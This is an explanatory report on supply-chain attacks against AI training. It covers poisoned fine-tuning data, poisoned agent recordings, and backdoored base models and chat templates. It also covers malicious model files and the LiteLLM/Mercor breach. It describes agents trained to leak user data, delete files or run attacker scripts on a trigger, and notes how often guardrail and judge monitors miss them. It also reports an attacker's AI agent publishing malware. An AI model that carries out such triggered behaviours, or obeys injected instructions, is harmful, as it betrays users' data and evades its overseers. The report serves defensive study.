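The researchers' proposed explanation is that the poisoned lists are ambiguous. Each poisoned list contains both a number task and the name Michael, so the student could associate German with either. The task is easier to associate with German because it makes up much more of each example. An ordinary chat contains no number task, so the association never shows there. The clean lists contain the same task without the German teacher, which leaves the name as the only reliable cue for German.

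They express this as a simple regression model, in which L is the fraction of the trait that the student shows when the trigger is present:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n꜀ is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant a represents the original model's resistance to associating the trait with the task, and the much larger constant c represents its resistance to associating the trait with the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. With only 100 poisoned examples and the same clean data, L is 0.06, because clean data can't make up for too little poison. The researchers chose the constants to show the shape of the curve, so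 the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72 per cent doesn't confirm the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why Gemma learned German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

The effect also appeared without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 600 requests from the user Michael, each answered with an outdated bird name. The models then showed the nineteenth-century persona in at most 10 per cent of their answers to Michael. When the training data also included 20,000 requests from other users, answered with names still in use, the rates rose to 71.9 and 77.3 per cent. A third experiment used examples of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the grading rule without doing the task properly, and each example included an instruction to do this. Under that instruction, a model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7 per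 cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent without the fine-tuning. When four fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate was 15.7 per cent.

A developer might try to dilute suspect data with unrelated data or with more data of the same kind, and the two have different effects. Unrelated data provides little contrast. Using general instructions in place of all the clean number lists produced no German, but replacing only half of the lists lowered the rate of German from 33.6 per cent to 28.4 or 10.4 per cent, depending on who had written the answers. More data of the same kind, which a developer would naturally collect, strengthened the backdoor. Dilution may therefore be a reasonable defence against a general shift in a model's behaviour but a poor one against a triggered behaviour.

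Testing a supplier's data separately can also miss a backdoor. A developer who fine-tuned a trial model on only the 5,000 German teacher's lists would have found nothing wrong, and the backdoor would have appeared only after the lists were added to the main dataset. Nobody has yet shown this in pretraining or in a large model, and the researchers in these experiments made the poison themselves. The effect did weaken when the poison was so diluted that the model saw less than one poisoned example per training batch on average.

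### Recordings of agents at work

Developers train agents on recordings of what an agent saw at each step of a task and what it did next. They buy these recordings, download them from public collections, or make them by having a teacher agent use websites and tools and keeping its successful attempts.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three points of attack: a dataset that the supplier has poisoned, a base model that already has a backdoor, and a website or tool that the attacker has altered to mislead the teacher agent. They used two standard benchmarks, one on customer service for a shop or airline and one on navigating websites. The attacker's goal was for the agent to learn to send the user's private information to the attacker's server when it met a trigger.

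| Point of attack | Tasks | Poisoned data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Customer service | 100 examples (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| Dataset | Websites | 454 examples (1%) | 99.1% |
| Collection environment | Customer service | 200 examples (5%) | 100% |
| Collection environment | Websites | 1,242 examples (2.3%) | 91.7% |
| Base model | Customer service | 50%, then clean fine-tuning | Above 90% |
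| Base model | Websites | 25%, then clean fine-tuning | 100% |

The attack became effective only above a sharp threshold of poisoned examples. In customer service, 40 examples had no effect, 80 produced a success rate of 1 per cent, and 100 produced 97 per cent. With 200 poisoned examples, models of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights all leaked data in more than 99 per cent of tasks, compared with 47 per cent for a model of 3 billion. As in the pretraining experiments by Hu's team, triggers made of ordinary language worked much better than random strings. The poisoned agents did their normal tasks about as well as clean ones, so performance scores did not reveal the poisoning.

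The attack on the collection environment requires no access to the dataset. It relies on prompt injection, in which an agent reads text on a page or in a tool's output and mistakes it for an instruction. The developer then saves the teacher agent's mistake as an example for the model in training to imitate. On the website tasks, the poisoned recordings had to pass two rounds of checks by other language models, which labelled each attempt with a goal and discarded the poor ones.

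Boisvert and colleagues tested the students using the injected instruction itself as the trigger. The students already followed it in 17 per cent of customer service tasks and 41 per cent of website tasks before fine-tuning, so the training made an existing weakness much worse. A backdoor triggered by an innocent-looking phrase would be harder to notice, but the experiment on collection environments did not include one.

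The defences did badly. Four guardrail models, which developers use to flag unsafe content, screened the poisoned datasets, and none caught more than 8 per cent of the bad examples in either setting. The most sensitive one also flagged about half of the clean customer service data, because it reacted to the addresses and card numbers that such data normally contains. The best result was on recordings from the altered websites, where a guardrail called AprielGuard caught 69.3 per cent of the poisoned examples with no false alarms. That would still have left more than 370 poisoned examples, and 225 were enough for the backdoor to begin working in the dataset attack on the same kind of tasks.

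Checks on the finished agent were no more reliable. One method looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights. It flagged every attack, but also 97 per cent of harmless customer service tasks and all the harmless website tasks. GPT-5 mini, used to judge the agent's actions, caught every attack on the website tasks with no false alarms but missed every attack on the customer service tasks. Those attacks are hard to judge because sending customer data to a server is sometimes part of the job, so a judge has to compare the action with the user's request and everything that happened before it.

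In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft's Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on the experiments in *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026). That team fine-tuned models with 4 and 9 billion weights on about 2,400 ordinary recordings of coding work, plus poisoned ones that taught the agent to delete the user's files, leak the user's commands or open the machine to remote control.

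With one poisoned recording for every four ordinary ones, or one for every two, the attacks succeeded at least 85.9 per cent of the time on tasks like those in training. On five unfamiliar code repositories, success depended far more on the dose, ranging from 32.7 to 63.4 per cent with one for every four and from 84.1 to 94.8 per cent with one for every two. The attack never worked on these repositories at doses of one for every ten or lower, although the team tested those doses with only one of the three behaviours.

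In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert and colleagues tested most of their agents on new tasks in the same shop or on the same websites, so 100 examples may be enough only when the agent's later work closely resembles its training. The two teams used different models and tasks, and neither tested the effect of this similarity alone. If the pattern holds, a contractor who supplies a small part of the data could backdoor an agent for familiar work but would struggle to make the backdoor work on unfamiliar tasks. Someone who trains and publishes a whole model, however, can use as much poisoned data as they like.

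### Simulated tasks for reinforcement learning

Each reinforcement learning task consists of a description of what to do, a simulated environment (such as a computer with a broken program on it), and a scoring program that checks the result. Developers write some tasks themselves and take others from outside sources, including public collections. A supplier could add a trigger to the environment or alter the scoring program to reward something harmful. The model would then learn whatever behavior the scoring program rewarded.

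There is little direct evidence for this attack. The closest experiment is *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), which studied coding agents that modify themselves and use benchmark tasks to evaluate the results. The paper tested benchmarks poisoned to encourage insecure code, such as code that omits a check on who may see a file. It showed that the attack is feasible in three such agents. An agent that had evolved on a poisoned benchmark could then write vulnerable code for a neutral task. These agents were not undergoing reinforcement learning, but they depend on a trustworthy score, as reinforcement learning does.

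Boisvert and colleagues expected that reinforcement learning on clean tasks would fail to remove an earlier backdoor wherever the score depends only on the outcome, because a backdoored agent still completes its tasks. They did not test this, but the results in *Kerkoporta* support it. After a short period of such training, the attack success rate went from 94.8 to 96.2 per cent for the smaller model and from 84.1 to 83.8 per cent for the larger one.

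The same training repaired the damage that poisoning had done to the models' ordinary abilities. On a benchmark of terminal tasks, poisoning had lowered the smaller model's score from 31.0 to 24.1 per cent, and the training raised it to 35.6. Anyone comparing these scores would have preferred the backdoored model to the original, which had not had the extra training. The training lasted only 12 steps for the smaller model and 22 for the larger, far fewer than a commercial developer would use. Boisvert and colleagues suggest scoring the steps an agent takes as well as the result, which could penalise a leak in the middle of a successful task, but they leave this for future work.

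### Controls on suppliers, raters and environments

Vetting starts with finding out who made the data. Help Net Security advises companies to ask model providers how they control their data sources and check for poisoning, and a developer can ask its contractors the same questions. Recording which supplier, and preferably which worker, produced each example lets the developer remove a suspect batch and retrain. However, *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, points out that such records improve transparency but don't establish that a model behaves safely. An intruder may also have tampered with the data of an honest supplier with a perfect record.

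Because of the results on dilution, a developer should test a new supplier's data in the mixture it will join, and compare the resulting model with one trained without that supplier's data. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a distinctive template or a tag naming the model that wrote the text, since these could act as triggers. They haven't tested the idea, and it would not remove a trigger that is part of the content.

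The obvious way to protect ratings is to give each comparison to several people from different suppliers. Suppose three raters vote on each pair, the developer assigns them at random, and attackers make up a share p of all raters. The attackers decide a vote when at least two of the three raters are theirs, which happens with probability 3p² − 2p³. If p is 5 per cent, they decide only 0.7 per cent of comparisons. To decide 5 per cent, they would need to make up between 13 and 14 per cent of raters. The calculation assumes that honest raters always agree on the right answer, which they don't, and it fails if the attackers can choose which pairs they see. Using three raters also triples the cost. Even so, a rater who disagrees with the others mainly on prompts that contain one particular phrase is worth investigating.

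Developers can protect the collection of recordings by having a teacher agent work on copies of websites and tools that they control, with no outside connection and no real customer data. This blocks an attacker who can edit only the live site, provided the copy was clean when the developer made it. However, copies are less realistic, and developers send agents onto the live web for its variety. Where they need the live web, they can discard any recording in which the agent contacts an address or changes a permission that the task didn't call for. Blocking outside connections isn't enough by itself, because an attacker could instead teach the agent to delete data or email it through an approved service, as Boisvert and colleagues note.

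Finally, a developer should keep some test tasks that no supplier has seen or helped to write. These can reveal a general change in behaviour, such as a model answering harmful requests that it used to refuse. They will reveal a backdoor only if they contain its trigger, which is more likely when the trigger is an ordinary phrase than when it is a rare string. Researchers have also built backdoors that respond to input length, so Help Net Security recommends checking that a model behaves consistently on short and long inputs.

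The tests should include familiar and unfamiliar work, and the agent should run in the software its users will have. Syros and colleagues made a backdoor that worked in one coding program when a particular tool was available. When they removed the tool or ran the model in a different program, the backdoor's success rate was zero.

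## Malicious model files and tampered base models

Most developers start from a downloaded model, which can harm them in two ways. The file may run hostile code on the computer that opens it, or its weights may contain a backdoor that passes into everything the developer builds on them. A malware scanner can catch hostile code but not a backdoor in the weights. Fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor, but it doesn't protect against hostile code, which runs when the file is opened.

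### How opening a file can run code

In memory, a model consists of large tables of numbers, called tensors, and the software objects that use them. Saving the model turns both into a sequence of bytes, and loading it rebuilds the objects. As Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *DITTO*, some file formats hold only data in a fixed layout, while others hold instructions for rebuilding the objects.

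Pickle, a Python format on which the PyTorch library has long relied, stores instructions that Python runs one by one as it opens the file. Most of them assemble numbers and lists, but some import a function from the user's computer and call it. Legitimate models need this to rebuild unusual components, but an attacker can use it to run system commands before the user has a model to inspect. *Beyond F1* (2026), a study of model scanners, points out that Python's documentation warns of the danger.

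Safetensors, a newer format, stores tensors and a description of their layout, but no executable instructions. Its loader rejects any file containing bytes that the description doesn't account for. GGUF, the usual format for running models on personal computers, also holds data, but its loaders ignore extra bytes at the end of the file.

Pickle is still in use. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based files in 9.3 per cent of them, including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a study that found monthly downloads from pickle repositories rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025.

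One defence is a restricted loader, such as PyTorch's weights-only mode, which allows only functions on an approved list. Restricted loaders also block some harmless models. PickleBall, a research loader, rejected 51 of 252 harmless models, including most of the image-recognition models from the popular YOLO family.

The other defence is to scan the file before opening it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, raised false alarms on 177 of the 706 harmless files in one of Qin's tests. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of those files "unsafe". Scanners also miss real attacks. The team tried three on malicious files whose packaging hid the pickle data from scanners but not from model-loading software, and none could read them. The team's own scanner follows a file's instructions without executing them and judges each function by how the file uses it. It caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark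 and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the 959 harmless ones, but the benchmark contains only attacks its designers already knew about.

### Code and templates that come with the weights

A new model design may include a component that no standard library supports, so its makers publish Python files alongside the weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined around 45,000 repositories with such code on five model-sharing platforms. The code runs with the user's full privileges, even when the weights are stored as safetensors.

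Hugging Face's transformers library runs this code only if the user turns on a setting. Two flaws disclosed in 2026 let attackers bypass it. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes how one entry in a model's configuration file could make the library fetch and run code from another repository with the setting off. Version 5.3.0 fixed this in March 2026. People had downloaded affected versions about 232 million times over the previous six months, but the flaw also required an optional package with only about 1.7 million downloads. The smaller figure is a better guide to the number of vulnerable installations. Nearly three months after the fix, affected versions still made up about 23 per cent of weekly downloads. The other flaw, recorded in OSV's public database of software flaws as *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), let an attacker's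 repository override the setting.

Chat templates are easier to overlook. A chat template is a small program that arranges the conversation into the exact text the model reads, and it runs before every reply. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added a few lines to the template so that it inserts a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contains a trigger phrase. They tested this on 18 models without changing any weights. The trigger reduced the models' average accuracy on factual questions from 90 to 15 per cent, but they performed normally without it. In one demonstration, a coding agent wrote clean code for a web application until the developer made an ordinary request that contained the trigger. The agent then added a link to the attacker's script and didn't mention the link in its summary of the changes.

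Running templates in a restricted environment doesn't prevent this, because the template only adds text, as templates normally do. Hugging Face's scans did not flag the altered files. Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing a model's template with the one the original developer published, although this would raise false alarms for the many organisations that customise templates for good reasons. A hub could also have people review every distinct template. In April 2026, the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face contained only 3,130.

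### Malicious models on Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day. All five were GGUF models advertised as "uncensored". *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) traces them to two accounts.

An account called Mir2k published two of them, which were downloaded 1,946 times in total. It had appended a Windows remote-control program to the end of each file, in a part that loaders never read. The chat templates were clean until 26 November, when the account replaced them with ones containing an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. If the user ran the command, it would unpack and start the hidden program. The other account's three models targeted coding agents. When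 a message contained a common phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script.

Loading these models was harmless in itself. A victim had to paste in the command or use an agent with permission to run commands, so the number of infected computers is probably well below the number of downloads. Düzgün also notes that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than the people who made them.

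Five in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but this is a minimum because the scan could find only what was online that day. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the scan analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them, and Fogel and colleagues warn that an attacker can disguise a template's logic to defeat pattern-based checks. Searching templates and file endings also cannot detect learned backdoors. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did worse than the scan, raising no alarm on the live files.

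Hugging Face had removed another set of malicious repositories two days before the scan. JFrog, a software security company, reported on 24 November that an AI agent had built and published models that steal passwords and access keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. The agent, an attack tool called ARTEX running on GPT-5.4, uploaded a fake version of a small Llama model that could run code through Python files, pickle files or a chat template. Current versions of PyTorch and transformers block the pickle and chat template methods by default, but the Python files run if the user allows remote code.

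Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's own test set off the malware, which published the agent's access key and database password. Five hours later the account, by then renamed, published a second model. It contained code but no weights, so pickle scanners had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The malware sent the stolen data to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, so a firewall that allows normal traffic to the hub would have let it through.

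### Names that mislead

An attacker can copy a harmless model, add hostile code and publish the result as an improved version. Siddiq and colleagues also describe attackers who take over a trusted maintainer's account or tamper with stored copies before they reach the user.

In 2026 a repository posing as an OpenAI release reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository Open OSS Privacy Filter* shows that it carried malware that took screenshots and copied sensitive files, such as those for cryptocurrency wallets. According to Claw Times, HiddenLayer found that automated accounts had probably supplied most of the repository's 667 likes and may have inflated the download count. Popularity is therefore weak evidence that a model is genuine. The user Mir2k had also created 12 empty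 repositories named after models whose release people expected soon.

The name of a closed account can be as risky as a fake name. If the hub lets someone else register it, any program that still requests the model under that name will download the new owner's files.

The hub is also a target. In July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face's internal systems using a dataset that ran code when the company's software processed it, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. The company told Axios that it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets (*Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026).

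### Stealing secrets during fine-tuning

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, showed that code downloaded with a model can hide secrets from the fine-tuning data in the model's weights. Companies with sensitive data often fine-tune on their own machines without a network connection and assume that this prevents leaks, but the attack can work there too.

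The malicious code is placed among the definitions of the model's layers, so it runs at every training step. When the training text contains something that looks like a password or an access key, the code creates extra training examples that link the secret to a numbered query. It also excludes these examples from the error figure that developers watch during training. Once the company offers the finished model to customers, the attacker sends the numbered queries and reads the secrets in the replies. Each reply includes a check code, which the attacker uses to distinguish memorized secrets from made-up ones.

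The researchers planted artificial secrets in three datasets, at about the density they had measured in a collection of real company emails. The attack recovered 98.4 to 100 per cent of the secrets exactly from a Llama model with 3 billion weights, and performance on the intended task fell by less than 3 per cent. An earlier attack that altered only the weights recovered none. The attack's capacity is limited, however, and recovery from the same model fell to 66.9 per cent when the secrets were nearly twice as dense.

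Four code scanners and 30 audits by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to detect the attack, and the audits described the code as unusual engineering. Training took 13.8 per cent longer, which a developer might notice only with a clean run for comparison. Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single example, stopped the attack but removed more than half of the benefit of fine-tuning, and the malicious code could switch it off. Developers give up less by removing passwords and keys from the data beforehand and refusing models that need their own code to run. Refusing such models is hard, however, because they make up nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face.

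### How a backdoor passes into fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning adjusts the downloaded weights only as much as needed to fit the new examples. Clean examples don't contain the backdoor's trigger, so the backdoor can survive fine-tuning, as the pretraining experiments showed. It may still fade, because it depends on weights that the model also uses for the tasks being trained.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, followed a backdoor through both stages of a coding agent's training. The backdoor made the agent upload a file of passwords and keys when it encountered a certain comment in the code. The attack success rate was 100 per cent at the start. Acting as the developer, the researchers then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 clean recordings of coding work and applied reinforcement learning on clean tasks.

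| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely affected what remained. These rates are for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, an agent that uploads the file 20 per cent of the time would have an 89 per cent chance of uploading it at least once in ten encounters with the trigger.

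To make the backdoor last, the researchers started from a standard approximation. Let L_b be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model reliably performs the planted behaviour. One step of clean training, of size η, changes it to roughly

L_b − η (g_b · g_c)

where g_b and g_c are the gradients, the directions in which the backdoor's loss and the clean loss rise fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and clean training strengthens the backdoor. If they conflict, it wears the backdoor away. An attacker therefore wants a low L_b at release and gradients that agree, and the strengthened version received extra training for both. The attacker needed to know what kind of work the agent would do but never saw the developer's data.

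Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, used the same principle to choose a trigger. Fine-tuning on clean examples of the task the backdoor targeted reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100 to 70 per cent, while theirs stayed at 100. Over several rounds of fine-tuning, ordinary backdoors lost between 50 and 70 per cent of their effect. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor triggered by the length of the input still worked about 40 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. The backdoor barely affected accuracy on the new task, which was 91.55 per cent, compared with 91.68 per cent for a model with a clean base.

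In the experiments by Boisvert's team, more than 90 per cent of attacks still worked after clean fine-tuning. Results range from 7 to 100 per cent, so a risk assessment can't assume a standard survival rate. The low figures also come from backdoors that weren't designed to survive fine-tuning. Zhan's largest model has a different weakness as evidence, because a developer who compared the backdoored versions with the untouched original would have suspected something. The original solved 33.7 per cent of a set of software tasks, while the backdoored versions solved less than 7 per cent.

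### Attacks split between harmless-looking parts

Developers often combine several fine-tuned models by merging their weights, which takes much less compute than training one model on all the tasks. An attacker can prepare models that behave well separately but form a backdoored model when merged. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the earlier version of this attack unrealistically required control of every model in the merger, and examines whether one prepared model could be enough. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) presents a related attack in which merging undermines the models' safety training. In both cases, the developer has to test the merged model as well as each download.

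An attack can also be split across files of different kinds. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) divided one between a settings file and a wrapper, the script that prepares prompts and edits replies. The wrapper altered the model's replies only if it contained a hidden marker and both the marker and the wrapper matched codes in the settings file. Someone who inspected only one of the files would find it hard to see what the two did together. On five recent models, the altered text appeared in 91 to 100 per cent of replies, and in 68 to 82 per cent after any one of four defences was applied. One of these defences was cryptographic signing of the weights but not the two files. Signing the whole bundle would block the attack if the developer has a trustworthy original to sign.

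The experiment inserted only harmless text, such as a banner. It also needed a secret key supplied on the machine running the wrapper, so an attacker who only published the files would need another way to deliver the key. A simpler version without a key would be easier to spot. Still, the wrapper is ordinary code, and developers should review it as carefully as any other program they install.

### A safe intake procedure

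A developer can reduce these risks by taking every downloaded model through the same five steps.

1. Pin the version. Follow the link from the original publisher's website and record the exact revision, since the files behind a name can change. A developer who had pinned the first Mir2k release would never have received the malicious template. But a pinned version may be malicious from the start, and that release already contained the hidden program.

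2. Quarantine the files on an isolated machine that holds no passwords, keys or private data. Code that runs there finds little to steal. Quarantine doesn't reveal code that waits for a particular environment, or a template that waits for a trigger.

3. Scan the files with more than one tool, compare the chat template with the publisher's, and read any Python code, wrapper and settings together. This leaves new kinds of attack, code disguised well enough to pass an audit, and learned backdoors, which require different tests.

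4. Convert pickle weights to safetensors, and rebuild GGUF files without any extra bytes. The conversion has to open the original file, so it belongs on the quarantined machine. OSV's *CVE-2025-14926* (2025) records a flaw in transformers that let a malicious checkpoint run code during conversion. A new format also preserves the weights exactly, including any backdoor, and the template may come along unchanged.

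5. Load the model without network access, using an up-to-date library with remote code switched off. This would have stopped the configuration flaw that Pluto Security found, because the library had to fetch the hostile code from another repository. If a server must download from the hub, the developer can still block it from uploading there, the route that the malware in the JFrog case used. Cutting the connection doesn't stop code from damaging local files, or from storing secrets in the weights if the developer has allowed model code after all. A learned backdoor also remains, and can do its damage once the developer gives the finished agent a network connection and real credentials.

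## Attacks on the software and hardware that run the training

A developer who has checked the data and the base model still has to train on software and hardware that other people made. The training program can read the data, change the weights and usually open the storage that holds the checkpoints. Hostile code in the program, or in the software or hardware it runs on, has the same access.

### The layers under a training run

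| Layer | Its job in a training run | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Code libraries | Supply ready-made routines, from PyTorch to small download tools | Everything the training program can read or change |
| Build system | Tests new code and packages it for use | A way into every copy it produces, and the passwords for publishing them |
| Job scheduler | Decides which machines run which jobs | The power to run jobs on the cluster and stop other people's |
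| Container | Bundles a program with its libraries and separates it from others on the same machine | After an escape, control of the machine and everyone's work on it |
| Cloud account | Rents machines and storage and sets permissions | Datasets and checkpoints to copy or replace, without touching a training machine |
| Accelerator | Does the calculations, usually on graphics processors (GPUs) | The data and weights in its memory |
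| Firmware | Starts and manages the hardware, beneath the operating system | Control that can survive a reinstallation and that security software may not see |
| Network | Carries data and weight updates between machines | The chance to read or alter them on the way |

An attacker who controls a lower layer can usually control the layers above it, because firmware and operating systems can interfere with any program they run. But the upper layers are easier to attack. Anyone can publish a library, while tampering with firmware usually requires an earlier break-in or physical access. Some layers have almost no protection of their own. PyTorch's security policy warns that, for speed, its tools for training across many machines send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere, so their security depends on keeping outsiders off the network.

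PyTorch was also the target of an early attack through a library. Its nightly builds, which are daily test versions, needed a package called torchtriton that the developers kept on their own server. In December 2022 somebody uploaded a hostile package with the same name to PyPI, the public index most Python programmers use to install libraries, and the installation tool installed the PyPI copy instead. Linux users who installed a nightly build between 25 and 30 December received code that collected login keys and other files and sent them out disguised as requests to look up internet addresses. The attack did not affect the stable releases. The developers renamed their package and registered the new name on PyPI.

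### How attackers got into LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program send requests to many companies' models through one interface. A training team could use it to have several models write synthetic data or grade answers. Programmers typically download it millions of times a day, according to figures from the security firm Snyk cited in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026).

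In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM through Trivy, an open-source security scanner they had already compromised. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy before each release to check for known flaws. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists three mistakes that let the attack spread to LiteLLM. The build didn't specify a version of Trivy, so it picked up the hostile one. All the steps of the build, from testing to publishing, shared one environment. The passwords for publishing LiteLLM were stored permanently in that environment, where the scanner could read them. An advisory from the Python community, which Openwall (2026) circulated the next day, also traces the attack to a password exposed through Trivy.

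With the stolen password, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI on 24 March, the first at 10:39 UTC. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so a user who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. In version 1.82.7, the malware ran only when a program loaded the affected part of the library. Version 1.82.8 also included it in a file that Python processes automatically, and Willison (2026) points out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing the package was enough to trigger it.

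The malware searched for login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and access tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware could also spread to whole Kubernetes clusters.

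Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* records that PyPI quarantined them at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. At a conservative one million downloads a day, there would have been about 28,000 downloads in 40 minutes or about 125,000 in three hours, although many would have been older versions that users requested by number. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the library before 16:00 that day to check, and this is the sensible window for defenders to use.

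Some victims had LiteLLM only because another package they used had installed it. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because the image specified exact versions of everything in it.

### What happened at Mercor

Mercor recruits specialists to write and grade training data, and Nolan lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among its customers. In early April Mercor confirmed that it was one of "thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM. It finished its investigation in June.

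Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data, including personal information. The intruder kept access for six days after PyPI removed the hostile packages. Mercor doesn't explain why, but stolen passwords would account for it, since they keep working until they are changed. The notice also calls LiteLLM a code scanner, apparently confusing it with Trivy.

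In a separate update, Mercor (2026) said that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, that it had found no fraudulent use of the data, and that no employee data was involved. It also said the effect on customers' information was very limited, because many customers have the experts work on the customers' own platforms. These are the company's own findings, although outside investigators, including Google's Mandiant, took part.

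The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed much more. Nolan reports that it claimed up to four terabytes, including source code and database records, and published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, puts the claim at hundreds of gigabytes. A complaint that the law firm Hausfeld summarises in *Mercor Data Breach* lists the stolen data as about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, 3 terabytes of video and identity documents, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data. These figures total just over four terabytes, but they come from public reports, so they don't independently confirm the group's claim. Security researchers blame the LiteLLM attack on a different group, TeamPCP. It is unclear how Lapsus$ got any of Mercor's data, though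 the two groups may have been working together.

For AI developers, the larger worry was that the thieves had learned how leading models are trained. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that training methods might have leaked and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. According to Benzinga, OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor while it checked whether its proprietary datasets had leaked, and said its users' data was safe. By December 2026 no laboratory had publicly confirmed losing training data or methods. In its statements, Mercor described copying but didn't say whether anyone had checked the training data for changes. An intruder with six days of access might have been able to alter some of it, so customers would want to compare the data they received in that period with clean copies.

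A spokesman confirmed that Meta had paused its work with Mercor, according to a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* later reported that Meta had ended the relationship. But Mercor wrote in June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us", which can be true only if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

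The breach hardly slowed Mercor's growth. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report that the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 rose 70 per cent to $614 million, about 91 per cent of it from companies that build foundation models. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported talks that would double Mercor's valuation. Contractors have sued Mercor, and HR Dive counted at least four proposed class actions in April alone. Mercor disputes the claims.

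### Why sharing a supplier concentrates risk

Suppose each data supplier has a 5 per cent chance of a serious breach each year, and five laboratories use one supplier each. If they use separate suppliers whose breaches are independent, the chance that all five laboratories lose data in the same year is about 3 in 10 million. If they all use the same supplier, it is 5 per cent. The average number of laboratories affected per year is 0.25 in both cases. At least one breach is more likely with separate suppliers (23 per cent, compared with 5 per cent), but a breach at a shared supplier affects all five laboratories.

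The 5 per cent wouldn't stay fixed. A supplier that holds several laboratories' projects is a more valuable target, so attackers will spend more on getting in. A large supplier can also spend more on defence. Mercor, for example, added round-the-clock monitoring after the breach and began regularly replacing its passwords and keys. Whether a shared supplier is safer on balance depends on whether the attackers' spending or the supplier's spending on defence grows faster, and customers can't easily see either.

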